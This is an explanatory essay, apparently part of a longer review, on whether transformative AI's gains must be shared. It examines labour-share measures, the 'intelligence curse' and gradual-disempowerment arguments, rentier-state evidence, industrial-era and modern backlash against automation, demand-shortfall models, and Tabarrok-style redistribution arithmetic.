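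| Jones and Tonetti: change takes decades | Some essential tasks are very hard to automate | Computing's share of GDP stays small as its price falls |

The headline labour share is a poor test of whether AI is moving income from workers to owners, because other things affect it too. The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind its recent decline largely predate the AI boom. Tax policy also affects it. The Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, explains that every dollar of tariff revenue counts towards the non-labour share of income, even though no owner receives it. Haver Analytics, a data company, removed such taxes from the figures and found no AI-driven fall by early 2026.

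A better measure is the network-adjusted capital share, one of the indicators proposed in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. It is the share of each dollar spent on a product that ends up with owners across the whole supply chain. The whole chain matters because a factory may look fully automated while people still build its machines and mine the metal. Trammell told Patel that the figure has been stable at around 50% for American computers and electronics. If it climbed towards 100% in a large industry, that would show that production was starting to run without labour, which has never happened before.

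Interest rates may give an earlier signal. The Stanford lab expects people who anticipate a much richer future to save less unless they get high returns, and productive new machines should push rates up too. Inflation and government borrowing also affect rates, so a rise would be stronger evidence if labour productivity accelerated at the same time.

Evidence about what people want is the hardest to get. Imas proposes asking customers how much they would pay for the same service with a person doing all of it, one part of it or none, and seeing how the answers change with price. A patient might accept an automated diagnosis but pay extra to hear it from a doctor. Few such survey data exist. Imas also says the main American database of occupations and their tasks is rarely updated and of poor quality, so economists have trouble tracking even the tasks AI is already doing.

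## The political argument: whether people need economic weight to keep their rights

Many forecasts of a falling labour share also predict enormous growth, so a society with transformative AI could probably afford to keep everyone comfortable. Whether it would do so is a political matter. Governments would have to tax the owners of machines and pay everyone else, year after year, and the people they paid could no longer threaten to stop working. Several writers on AI doubt that such an arrangement would last. Their argument has four steps:

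1. Rulers and elites have shared power and income with ordinary people partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight.
2. Transformative AI would do the work, generate the tax revenue and take over much of the policing and fighting.
3. Rulers and elites could then withdraw rights and payments at little cost to themselves.
4. Rights and payments will therefore be secure only if people gain lasting control over government, AI or its profits before they lose their leverage.

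The danger depends largely on how far elites shared power because they needed people's economic contribution. If that was the main reason, the end of that need would be a disaster, but it might change little if elections, courts and a belief in equal rights now sustain themselves.

### How people could lose their leverage

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money, as workers and taxpayers, and affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. A government funded by taxes on wages benefits from good schools, roads and courts because they raise citizens' earnings. A technology company that needs scarce engineers offers them high salaries and perks such as free laundry. If AI did the work, this spending would bring in nothing. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive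 the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and be governed worse than others.

Teaching is their example. Most parents may always want a human teacher, but a government that no longer needs skilled workers has less reason to pay for schools. Imas's relational sector has a similar problem, since people can only pay for human services if they have an income.

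Elections give people influence apart from their economic weight, and AI does not directly remove it. Drago and Laine reply that institutions tend to follow economic incentives in the long run, and that a country paying its citizens a basic income could fall behind one that didn't. For illustration, suppose one country reinvests all its surplus and grows by 20% a year, while a second gives a quarter of its surplus to its citizens and grows by 15%. After 20 years, the first country's economy is 2.3 times as large as the second's, but the second's is 16 times its original size. The second country could afford both the payments and a strong army, unless rivals were determined to conquer it or buy up everything it needed.

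In the intelligence curse, powerful people neglect everyone else because they benefit from doing so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that could sideline the powerful too, without anyone choosing it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and because these systems can't run without people. Tax offices rely on most citizens paying willingly. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the population from which it recruits them risks a coup. AI could replace officials, police and soldiers as well as workers, and any company or country that kept people in charge would fall behind its competitors.

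Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may live well on dividends or a basic income, with low crime and efficient public services, but elections make less and less difference. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. Relative disempowerment could happen even with generous payments, so redistribution alone would not be enough to prevent it.

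Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such scenarios leave out people's reactions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that every feedback loop in these scenarios makes the decline worse, whereas real societies produce movements, counter-movements and open conflict, often in response to what people expect rather than what has happened. This is a good reason not to treat the decline as automatic, but resistance may itself need leverage, since a strike works only when the employer needs the strikers.

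Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, that democracy ultimately rests on the economy needing the whole population. If the economy no longer did, he argues, a small group could control policy through its money, and other citizens would have no economic weight to oppose it. He compares today's fortunes with that of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, whose wealth came to about 2% of American GDP. An equivalent fortune would now be $600 billion, and Elon Musk's had already reached about $700 billion when Amodei wrote. He can imagine AI and chip companies worth $30 trillion, with personal fortunes well into the trillions.

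Great wealth doesn't automatically bring control. Rockefeller could not stop the courts from breaking up his company, Standard Oil, in 1911, or the country from adopting a federal income tax two years later. But American industry then depended on millions of workers who could strike as well as vote.

Amodei's remedies include progressive taxation, perhaps aimed at AI companies, and more giving by the rich. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Philanthropy fits poorly with his diagnosis, because it relies on the goodwill of the powerful, which people without leverage could not count on. He also has an interest in the outcome. Supporting a tax on AI companies goes against Anthropic's immediate financial interest, but he warns billionaires that if they don't back a good tax they will get a bad one "designed by a mob", and AI companies would probably do better under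 a tax they helped design.

### Theories of the middle class and democracy

Long before AI, scholars disagreed about why prosperity and democracy go together. In 1959 the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset showed that richer, more urban and better-educated countries were more often democratic. He thought a large middle class steadied politics by rewarding moderate parties and punishing extremist ones, while rising incomes made the poor less receptive to extremism. On this account, democracy depends much more on people's security and education than on their bargaining power, so a country whose citizens lived well on payments from AI companies might stay democratic.

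Barrington Moore put more weight on property and class conflict. In *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966), he compared the political development of countries including England, France, the United States, Japan and China. He concluded that democracy required a bourgeoisie, by which he meant merchants and manufacturers whose wealth was independent of the crown and the great landowners. An office worker with a mortgage is middle class in today's sense but has little of that independence. Moore's theory suggests that a class of people living on government payments would be a poor check on the government.

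Work from the 2000s by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson came closest to the argument about AI. In their models, elites extend the vote when poorer people can threaten revolution. Promising higher transfers is not enough, because people know the elite could break its promise once the threat passes. Extending the vote makes the promise believable because it changes who sets future taxes. A large middle class makes democracy safer for the elite because middle-class voters want less redistribution than the poor do.

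The same models suggest that an elite would try to end democracy when it expects to lose more from taxes than from a takeover. AI could change both losses. If most income went to capital, voters would have reason to tax that income much more heavily. If machines did the policing and the fighting, a takeover would need fewer willing people. High average incomes may still offer democracy some protection. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975.

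It is hard to separate these theories using historical evidence, because people's incomes, property and bargaining power grew together in most countries that became rich and democratic. Oil-rich countries are a useful comparison because their governments can collect large revenues without relying much on their citizens' work.

### What oil money did to governments

Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it lives largely on income from outside, usually oil sales, and has less need to tax its own people. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, ran the first large statistical test of whether such income harms democracy. He used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. He tested whether oil exports as a share of GDP predicted the score five years later, after allowing for the country's earlier score, its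 income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD's group of advanced economies.

A country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, had a democracy score about 1.5 points lower as a result. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports, which employ many people and bring governments little revenue, did not. Oil did more damage in poorer countries. In a country of 20 million people with an income of $800 a head, a new oilfield producing $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93, compared with only 0.16 if income were $8,000 a head. Ross noted that big oil discoveries had done no visible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

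Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect on democracy when he used a fixed-effects model, which compares each country only with itself at other times. This controls for lasting differences between countries, such as culture and colonial history, that may affect both oil dependence and democracy.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo assembled data going back to 1800, applied fixed effects and found no resource curse. They concluded that 45 of 53 countries that relied on natural resources had either benefited or been unaffected.

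Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis on the same data and found that the result depends on the period. No country produced even $100 of oil per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949, which means that much of the long record can't show the effects of oil wealth. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies also took most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, oil-producing and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 per person, and at five times the rate of those producing $500. This result held when fixed effects were included. Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo had counted oil countries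 as unharmed if they became somewhat more democratic, although countries without oil had done so much faster.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used three measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect of oil income. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, list cases that fit the resource-curse theory poorly. Oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and Indonesia and Mexico, both oil producers, ended long-standing authoritarian rule. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) makes the narrower claim that petroleum helps authoritarian governments last longer.

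That narrower claim has the best evidence, but it only partly supports the argument about AI. It suggests that AI revenue could help an existing dictatorship survive. It gives much less reason to expect an established democracy to become a dictatorship, although Venezuela did so while its government depended on oil revenue.

Andersen and Ross found that oil started to hold back democracy when the money went to governments instead of companies. This is also a problem for some plans to share AI's gains, because a government that took a large share of AI profits would have a rentier state's finances, even if it meant to distribute the money. Leaving the money with the companies isn't clearly safer. The oil companies were mostly foreign and took their profits abroad, whereas American AI companies can use theirs to influence their own government.

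Even where oil frees a ruler from needing taxpayers, how well the population lives varies widely. *The Intelligence Curse* compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, using work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each from the 1970s. In Oman, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is therefore wrong to include Oman among countries where oil has left most citizens in abject poverty.

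Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman and most other Gulf monarchies are generous because threats of revolt made it worthwhile for rulers to buy support. Drago and Laine accept this but expect such threats to be of little use in an AI economy, because a government with good surveillance and autonomous drones could detect a revolt early and crush it. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the intelligence curse.

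Norway is the usual example of a country that stayed democratic after finding oil. It taxes oil profits at 78% and has saved the proceeds in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden cautions that Norway already had a stable democracy, honest officials and a critical press when it found oil. Norway is also a weak test of what happens when a government doesn't need its people, because oil supplies about 30% of its revenue and most of the rest depends on Norwegians working and spending.

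### Pensioners and disabled people

Democracies already pay large sums to people who do little or no paid work. Public pensions cost OECD countries about 8% of GDP on average, and support for disabled people costs roughly another 2%. If governments looked after only those who brought in money, they would have cut these programmes to almost nothing long ago.

Pensions are partly consistent with the argument. Most pensioners used to work, and today's workers support pensions because they expect to draw one. Retired people also vote in large numbers and organise well. If so, their influence comes from votes and shared expectations, neither of which requires them to be producing anything now. People whose disabilities have always prevented them from working are harder to reconcile with the argument, since governments pay them without any past or future contribution in return. But they are a small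 group, so paying them costs taxpayers relatively little.

The American disability programme illustrates how secure such payments are. In the early 1980s the government reviewed its disability rolls and removed several hundred thousand people. Many won their benefits back on appeal, federal courts resisted the policy, and in 1984 Congress passed a law restricting removals, with no votes against the final bill. The recipients had almost no economic power, and they suffered for several years before the policy was corrected.

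These cases show that elections and courts can protect people who lack economic leverage when they are a minority in a country of workers, but we can't infer from them what would happen if nearly everyone depended on payments. The recipients would be almost the whole electorate, and so harder to outvote. But the payments would cost far more, and the few people funding them would have much more reason to avoid doing so.

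### Whether sharing could come too late

In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI argue against waiting for AI to displace people before redistributing. By then, they think, the owners of AI could be strong enough to avoid serious taxation and everyone else too weak to insist on it. They prefer to spread skills, access to AI and ownership in advance, and cite the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for American veterans' education and helped them buy homes and start businesses. Drago and Laine add the historian Walter Scheidel's finding that large falls in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and almost never from peaceful political choice.

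The oil industry's history shows that governments can act late against very powerful firms. By the early 1970s a few giant companies had controlled most of the world's oil profits for decades, and governments much weaker than today's great powers took those profits from them within a few years. Norway introduced a special tax on oil profits in 1975, after production had begun. But ordinary people in many oil countries gained little from nationalisation, which suggests that making a government share revenue is harder than getting the revenue from companies. Oil companies also couldn't move their oilfields, whereas AI companies may be able to shift profits abroad.

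Acting early is difficult because voters who still have jobs have little reason to accept large changes. Huang and Manning concede that support for a basic income may come only after the labour market collapses. Support for their own proposals could come just as late, though these would have to start even sooner. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive, but a later government could repeal the tax. An early law would still have some advantage, because opponents would have to take away a benefit people were used to rather than block a new one.

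If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, securing a say in future decisions early is more valuable than securing payments. Voting rights, independent courts and limits on who may command automated police and armies would all protect later payments. Schemes that give citizens control of capital might too, if they carry real votes. Drago and Laine doubt that institutions alone would withstand the incentives, so they also want AI that keeps people economically useful.

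How quickly people lose their economic leverage also matters. If AI took over nearly all work within a few years, people might have little time to use their leverage before losing it. If Jones and Tonetti are right that a few hard-to-automate tasks will persist for decades, the people who do them would have more power to disrupt the economy than most workers have today. They might use it on everyone's behalf, as broad labour movements sometimes have, or only to raise their own pay.

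### Whether income is enough for a middle class

By the usual definition, a country where everybody lived on the same government payment would be entirely middle class, since every household would have the median income. People making the political argument would not accept that as success, because they value the middle class for things that have so far tended to come with a middle income. A payment might provide some of these better than others.

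A payment could replace earnings as a source of security, which was central to Lipset's account. Work also brings people together where they can organise, and gives them labour they can withhold. Pensioners show that people can organise around a benefit instead, though usually after a lifetime of jobs, unions and other associations. Property gives people some independence from both employers and the state. The philosopher John Rawls, whom Huang and Manning follow, preferred a "property-owning democracy", with capital and skills widely spread, to a welfare state that supports people but leaves most capital in a few hands. A small shareholding that its owner can neither sell nor vote would provide income but little independence.

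Jobs may also teach people things that help them judge their governments. *The Division of Understanding* (2026) presents a theory in which voters draw on knowledge from their work. If AI automates specialised tasks, more people move into coordinating the work of others and come to understand policy better. If it automates the coordinating instead, understanding falls. The theory doesn't establish which will happen, but if understanding does fall, payments would not make up for the loss.

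*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on what people would miss without work. Julian Jacobs, who works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with funding from Google DeepMind. He found that 26% of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits, while a third valued the work itself most, 23% the company of others and 17% the status. These shares were similar across income groups and between manual and office workers. Most people said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth said they would stay even for 120% of it.

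Jacobs also found that, among workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, those who valued work for its purpose, company or status showed the sharpest increase in the belief that the political system is rigged. The survey can't show that AI caused the distrust, since pessimists may expect the worst of both AI and politics. But earlier studies that Jacobs reviews found that workers who lost out to automation often turned to right-wing populist parties even where governments had compensated them. Although Lipset expected security to make voters moderate, those studies suggest that replacing lost wages may not be enough to do it.

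## The transition argument: public consent and consumer spending

Some writers predict that a transition to transformative AI would stall if most people expected it to make them worse off. They might obstruct the technology, or firms might run out of customers as wages fell. If either prediction is right, AI companies and their shareholders have a selfish reason to share the gains.

The prediction that people would obstruct AI is in tension with the fear that they will lose their leverage, since anyone able to stop AI still has power. Both could be right at different times. People would have the most influence early on, while employers still needed them, but few would have lost anything by then.

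### Wages and machine-breaking in industrial Britain

Britain's industrial revolution is the usual test case, because for decades workers gained little from it. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, finds that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46% but real wages (pay adjusted for living costs) rose by only 12%. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits rose from 20% to over 40%. Between 1840 and 1900 real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%. Someone who had started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 55 when that period began.

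In Allen's explanation, new machines made capital scarce and roughly doubled the profit rate. Owners saved and invested much of their profit, and once there was enough capital to use the new technology fully, wages rose with productivity. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, used newer data and found that labour's share of income had changed little. Pay kept up with productivity when adjusted for the prices of what workers made, but lagged when adjusted for the prices of what they bought. The two accounts explain the stagnation differently, but in both, workers' living standards lagged behind output.

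From 1811, textile workers known as Luddites smashed knitting frames, shearing frames and power looms in the Midlands and the north of England. Yorkshire's cloth finishers had first asked Parliament to enforce a 1551 ban on one of the machines that threatened them. Parliament repealed the ban in 1809, and in 1812 it made frame-breaking punishable by death. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected districts, the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, and the machines kept spreading.

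In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that for centuries rulers often blocked machines that replaced workers, for fear of riots. British governments supported the machines because manufacturers and merchants had gained political influence, and because a country that refused new technology would fall behind its rivals. The losers could not vote these governments out, since even after the reform of 1832 roughly four men in five had no vote. People who lose from AI in a democracy can vote, so Frey thinks another long period of stagnant pay could end in restrictions on the technology.

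Britain is still a counterexample to the claim that a transition can't succeed without compensating the losers, but an imperfect one, because its parishes ran a system of poor relief that was large for its time. The economists Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun found that English counties that spent more on relief between 1650 and 1830 had less unrest and more innovation. Resistance also sometimes worked. In the Swing riots of 1830, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines across southern England, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that farmers did not bring the machines back on the old scale. But the labourers, who had no vote, could not stop industrialisation as a whole.

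### How automation and imports have changed votes

Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen tested the modern half of the argument on the 2016 American presidential election. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry had installed, then compared that exposure with the change in the Republican vote since 2012. More exposed areas moved further towards Donald Trump. The economists calculated that he would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the election, if robot use had not grown in the preceding years. Fewer than 80,000 votes out of nearly 14 million decided those states, so even a small effect could have changed the result.

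Like automation, import competition removes jobs from particular places while most consumers gain. David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi compared American areas by their exposure to Chinese goods, using Chinese sales to other rich countries to separate the effect of China's growth from local troubles. They estimated that Trump would have lost the same three states, and North Carolina, if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that British regions hit harder by Chinese imports voted more heavily to leave the European Union in 2016. A typical difference in exposure (one standard deviation) went with a Leave vote about two percentage points higher, in a referendum that Leave won by just under four.

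Voters hurt by imports have sometimes moved to the left. Another group of economists, including Justin Pierce and Peter Schott, found that American counties exposed to competition from China moved towards the Democrats in the 2000s, when Democrats in Congress were more likely to support limits on imports and help for workers. Voters seem to have turned to whichever party offered protection.

None of these studies measured opposition to technology itself. Voters in places with more robots helped elect Trump, whose administration has since tried to speed up the construction of data centres. Angry people can vote out a government without slowing the adoption of the machines that replaced them, so the evidence for political upheaval is stronger than the evidence that AI will stall.

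Compensation may soften the reaction. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that President George W. Bush lost votes between 2000 and 2004 where foreign competition had cost jobs, but fewer where the government had approved more of the affected workers for retraining and income support. But the studies of displaced workers that Jacobs reviews suggest such help is often not enough, and some of these voters may want their jobs back more than payments.

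### Opposition to data centres

In 2026, most organised resistance to AI in the United States has been to data centres. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) reports that towns or counties in at least 14 states had paused new data centres by December 2025. By March 2026, legislators in at least 11 states had proposed statewide pauses, but no state had enacted one, according to *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (KBIA, 2026). Maine's legislature passed a pause in April, but the governor vetoed it, according to *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (Common Dreams, 2026).

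Opponents did much better locally. In August, Durham County in North Carolina adopted a nine-month moratorium by four votes to one, and WHQR's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026) reports that the dissenter objected to its exemption for smaller sites. On 3 November, voters in ten states chose new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Most of these were not bans. Many restrict only sites that draw more than 25 megawatts, or pause development for a few months. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) reports that at least six localities banned construction outright, far fewer than its headline implies.

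The New Republic cites an August survey in which 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. Attitudes to AI in general are also negative. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

But the campaigns have mainly been about electricity, water, noise and land. Neighbours would still object to higher electricity bills if everyone received a generous basic income, so these votes are weak evidence that people who fear for their jobs will block AI. They are better evidence that people use a veto when they have one. Developers can often win local consent by paying for it, for example by funding their own power supply, which shares the gains on a small scale.

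The vetoes also have limits. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a pause after a state senator threatened legal action. A company that one county turns away can build in another, and the first county's residents can still use its AI. According to National Law Review, restrictions also make existing data centres more valuable by limiting new competition, so local opposition could enrich some of their owners.

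Enough local refusals could still slow AI a lot. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider it possible that public resistance will keep AI's economic effects small. So in a democracy, sharing the gains is useful insurance for anyone who wants the transition to go ahead. But it isn't a necessary condition, because governments can override opponents, as Britain's did, and countries that don't need their people's consent could carry on.

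### How spending could fall short

The consumer spending argument doesn't depend on anyone's politics. If automation moves income from workers to owners, and owners save more of each extra dollar, consumer spending falls. Suppose 10% of national income moves this way, and workers spend 95 cents of each dollar while owners spend 60 cents. Consumer spending then drops by 3.5% of national income, or roughly $1 trillion a year in the United States. Firms sell less and lay off more people, who then spend less, so sales fall again.

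But the money owners save can still add to demand, because they may use it to build factories or lend it to someone who will spend it. Demand falls short only if people want to save more than firms and governments want to borrow at the current interest rate. Britain's workers gained little for decades during industrialization, yet output kept growing, and Allen argues that the owners' savings paid for that growth.

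Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain in *The AI Layoff Trap* why firms might not stop replacing workers with AI before they ruin their own market. In their model, identical firms in one industry each decide how much work to give to AI. If a firm replaces a worker paid $100 with AI that does the same task for $30, it saves $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits and is $70 worse off. The worker would have spent half of that $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If there are seven firms, the one that dismissed the worker bears only $5 of the loss, and its rivals bear the rest.

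Fitting AI into a business also gets harder with each further task. Firms therefore stop at:

share of tasks automated = (saving per task − the firm's own lost sales) ÷ integration cost

where the integration cost measures how quickly the difficulty rises. At $100, a value taken from one of the paper's examples, each firm automates (70 − 5) ÷ 100, or 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would subtract the whole $35 and automate 35%. By acting separately they throw away nearly three-quarters of the extra profit that AI could have brought them, and workers' income falls by about 45% instead of 25%. No firm can escape by holding back, because its rivals' layoffs would cut its sales anyway.

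These firms still earn more than they would if nobody had automated, so the example shows waste rather than collapse. The outcome is worse if AI is only slightly cheaper than people. If AI did the task for $80, it would save $20 but cost the industry $35 in sales. Together, the firms would earn the most by automating nothing, yet each would automate 15% of its tasks.

Several of the model's assumptions may exaggerate the problem. It assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry, though even if they spent half their profits there, firms would still automate 61% of tasks. A more serious difficulty is that the model assumes every product gets sold. Lower spending only reduces prices, so the model shows lower profits but no idle factories, and dismissed workers' remaining money buys more. The model also leaves out investment and interest rates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that adding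 other industries would make the problem worse, because dismissed workers would cut their spending there too.

Their results also give limited support to sharing as the solution. In the model, taxing profits and paying everyone a basic income raises sales but doesn't change how much each firm chooses to automate, because the payment doesn't depend on that choice. Replacing more of the dismissed workers' pay narrows the gap, but only a tax on automation closes it. Anyone who accepts the model should therefore want to slow automation at least as much as to share its proceeds.

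### When the young can't save

Automation could also undermine itself by reducing saving. In *Robots Are Us* (2015), the economists Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs modelled people who work when young, save part of their wages and live off the savings in old age. The next generation's machines and buildings therefore depend on today's wages. In the model, software that stays useful for longer raises output at first, but firms then need fewer people to write new code. Wages fall, the young save less, and the economy ends up with less capital.

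Suppose the young earn $60 and save half, leaving $30 of capital for the next period. If robots cut their wages to $40, they leave only $20, and the next generation is poorer still unless the robots are productive enough to make up the difference. In a companion paper, *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) found that the young and later generations are more likely to lose when people save little. In some versions of their model, small improvements in robots harm people and large ones help them. Redistribution between generations can ensure that everyone gains.

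This model comes closer than the others to making sharing necessary, at least for later generations to benefit. But it depends on retired owners using up their wealth. If rich families reinvest and leave their fortunes to their children, as Trammell and Patel expect, capital keeps growing even when the young earn little.

The remedy would also depend on which story was true. In *Robots Are Us* the economy saves too little, so capital is scarce and interest rates are high. In the argument about missing customers it tries to save too much, and rates are low. The two are easy to confuse because consumption can fall in both. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy in which automation lowers low-skilled pay and consumption and leaves a fifth less capital. The paper attributes this to a combination of causes, including machines that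 wear out faster, and warns against blaming weak demand alone.

### What could fill the gap

Central banks can respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates, which encourages firms to invest and owners to spend. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model this with workers who spend all their income and owners who save much of theirs. AI raises the capital share from 40% to 43% and lets the economy produce 10% more. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) where it was, output falls by 7% instead, and workers' consumption by about 12%. If it sets the rate to keep everyone employed, the economy booms, and workers' consumption dips before rising above its old level. Fornaro and Wolf chose the numbers for illustration and do not predict a slump.

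Central banks could fail in two situations. Early on, AI reduces firms' need for workers, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut nominal pay, so prices have to rise for real wages to fall, and the central bank must choose between inflation and unemployment. Later, once the investment boom fades, workers' weak spending may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, and central banks can hardly set rates that low. In the example where this happens, the real rate starts at only about 0.5%.

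A rate cut also can't be aimed at the people who need it. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) point out in the Bank of Canada paper *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* that lower rates raise spending everywhere, including in industries that AI has not affected.

For now, AI is adding to demand. In *AI and the global economy*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) put spending on data centres and similar projects at around 1% of GDP in the most exposed economies. Rising share prices have also encouraged households that own shares to spend more. New York Fed economists, writing on Liberty Street Economics (2026), find that this demand has been pushing prices up. Dynan and colleagues note that faster growth should also raise interest rates, which would give central banks more room to cut rates later.

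This support could disappear just as layoffs increase. AI firms' share of the American stock market rose from 24% to 40% between 2022 and 2025, and these firms now borrow heavily to build. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute thinks share prices support spending more than AI investment does, and are more fragile. If share prices fell sharply, shareholders would spend less and AI firms would stop building, while people who had lost their jobs were already spending less.

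Governments could then spend instead. The Daily Star's *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* notes that Western governments injected more than 6% of GDP during the pandemic, and output and employment recovered quickly. It says they probably would not do so again for a slower and vaguer threat, after years of inflation and large deficits. Fornaro and Wolf suggest a wage subsidy funded by a tax on owners, which would support workers' spending and reduce inflation by holding down firms' costs.

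A lasting slump would therefore happen only if interest rates were near zero, governments were unwilling to borrow or tax, and owners neither spent nor invested enough. Sharing income with ordinary households would help in that case, because they spend most of what they get. But a government could also make up the missing spending by buying weapons or power stations, so the argument doesn't show that sharing is necessary. Companies that sell to ordinary households, such as supermarkets and carmakers, have the clearest commercial interest in sharing, while makers of chips and robots could go on selling to one another.

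## How much money would have to move

If AI made a country much richer, a modest tax on owners might be enough to keep workers' incomes from falling. The same protection would take a large part of national income if AI moved income from workers to owners without adding much to output. The labour share alone is not enough to tell these cases apart, because workers' total pay is the labour share multiplied by GDP.

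### Breaking even

In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Marginal Revolution, September 2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok calculates how far labour's share of GDP could fall without leaving workers as a whole worse off than they would be without AI. Suppose GDP per person is 100 today and would grow by 2% a year without AI, with workers receiving 60% of it. After ten years GDP would be 122 and workers would get 73. If AI raises growth to 5% a year, GDP reaches 163 instead, and workers need only 45% of it to get the same 73. If growth is 10%, GDP reaches 259 and the break-even share is 28%.

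If labour's share falls below the break-even point, the gap is the amount that governments would have to transfer:

transfer as a share of GDP = labour share without AI × (GDP without AI ÷ GDP with AI) − labour share with AI

Tabarrok applies this to three views of AI. A pessimist who follows Acemoglu expects AI to be too unproductive to replace many workers profitably. Growth is 2.1% and labour's share falls to 56.6%, so workers need a transfer of about 2.7% of GDP. An optimistic economist expects automation to create new work for people as well. Growth is 4.1% and labour's share is 51.4%, above the break-even share of 48.9%, so workers end up about 5% better off than without AI and need no transfer. A technological optimist such as Amodei expects AI to displace three-quarters of labour income. Labour's share drops to 22.9%, but growth is 10%, so a transfer of 5.3% of GDP is enough.

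Tabarrok thinks a transfer of that size is manageable. US payroll taxes already take about 6% of GDP, so the government could make most of the transfer by cutting those taxes and raising others. He accepts that people without jobs would also need payments, because a payroll tax cut wouldn't help them.

He also accepts that redistribution becomes very difficult if labour's share collapses while growth stays ordinary. If the share falls to 22.9% but growth is only 3%, GDP reaches 134 after ten years, and workers need 54.4% of it to get their 73. The transfer is 31.5% of GDP, nearly twice what the federal government now collects in taxes. Owners would have to give up 41% of their income, compared with 7% at 10% growth. They would still be about 25% richer than without AI, so the money would exist, but few governments have taken so much from one group.

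The answer also depends on what counts as protecting workers. Tabarrok compares their pay with what they would have earned without AI. A less generous government might only stop pay from falling below today's level, and a more generous one might preserve labour's 60% share. If labour's share falls to 22.9% after ten years, those targets require the following transfers, as a share of GDP:

| Annual growth with AI | Keep today's pay | Match pay without AI | Keep a 60% share |
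|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| 3% | 21.7% | 31.5% | 37.1% |
| 5% | 13.9% | 22.0% | 37.1% |
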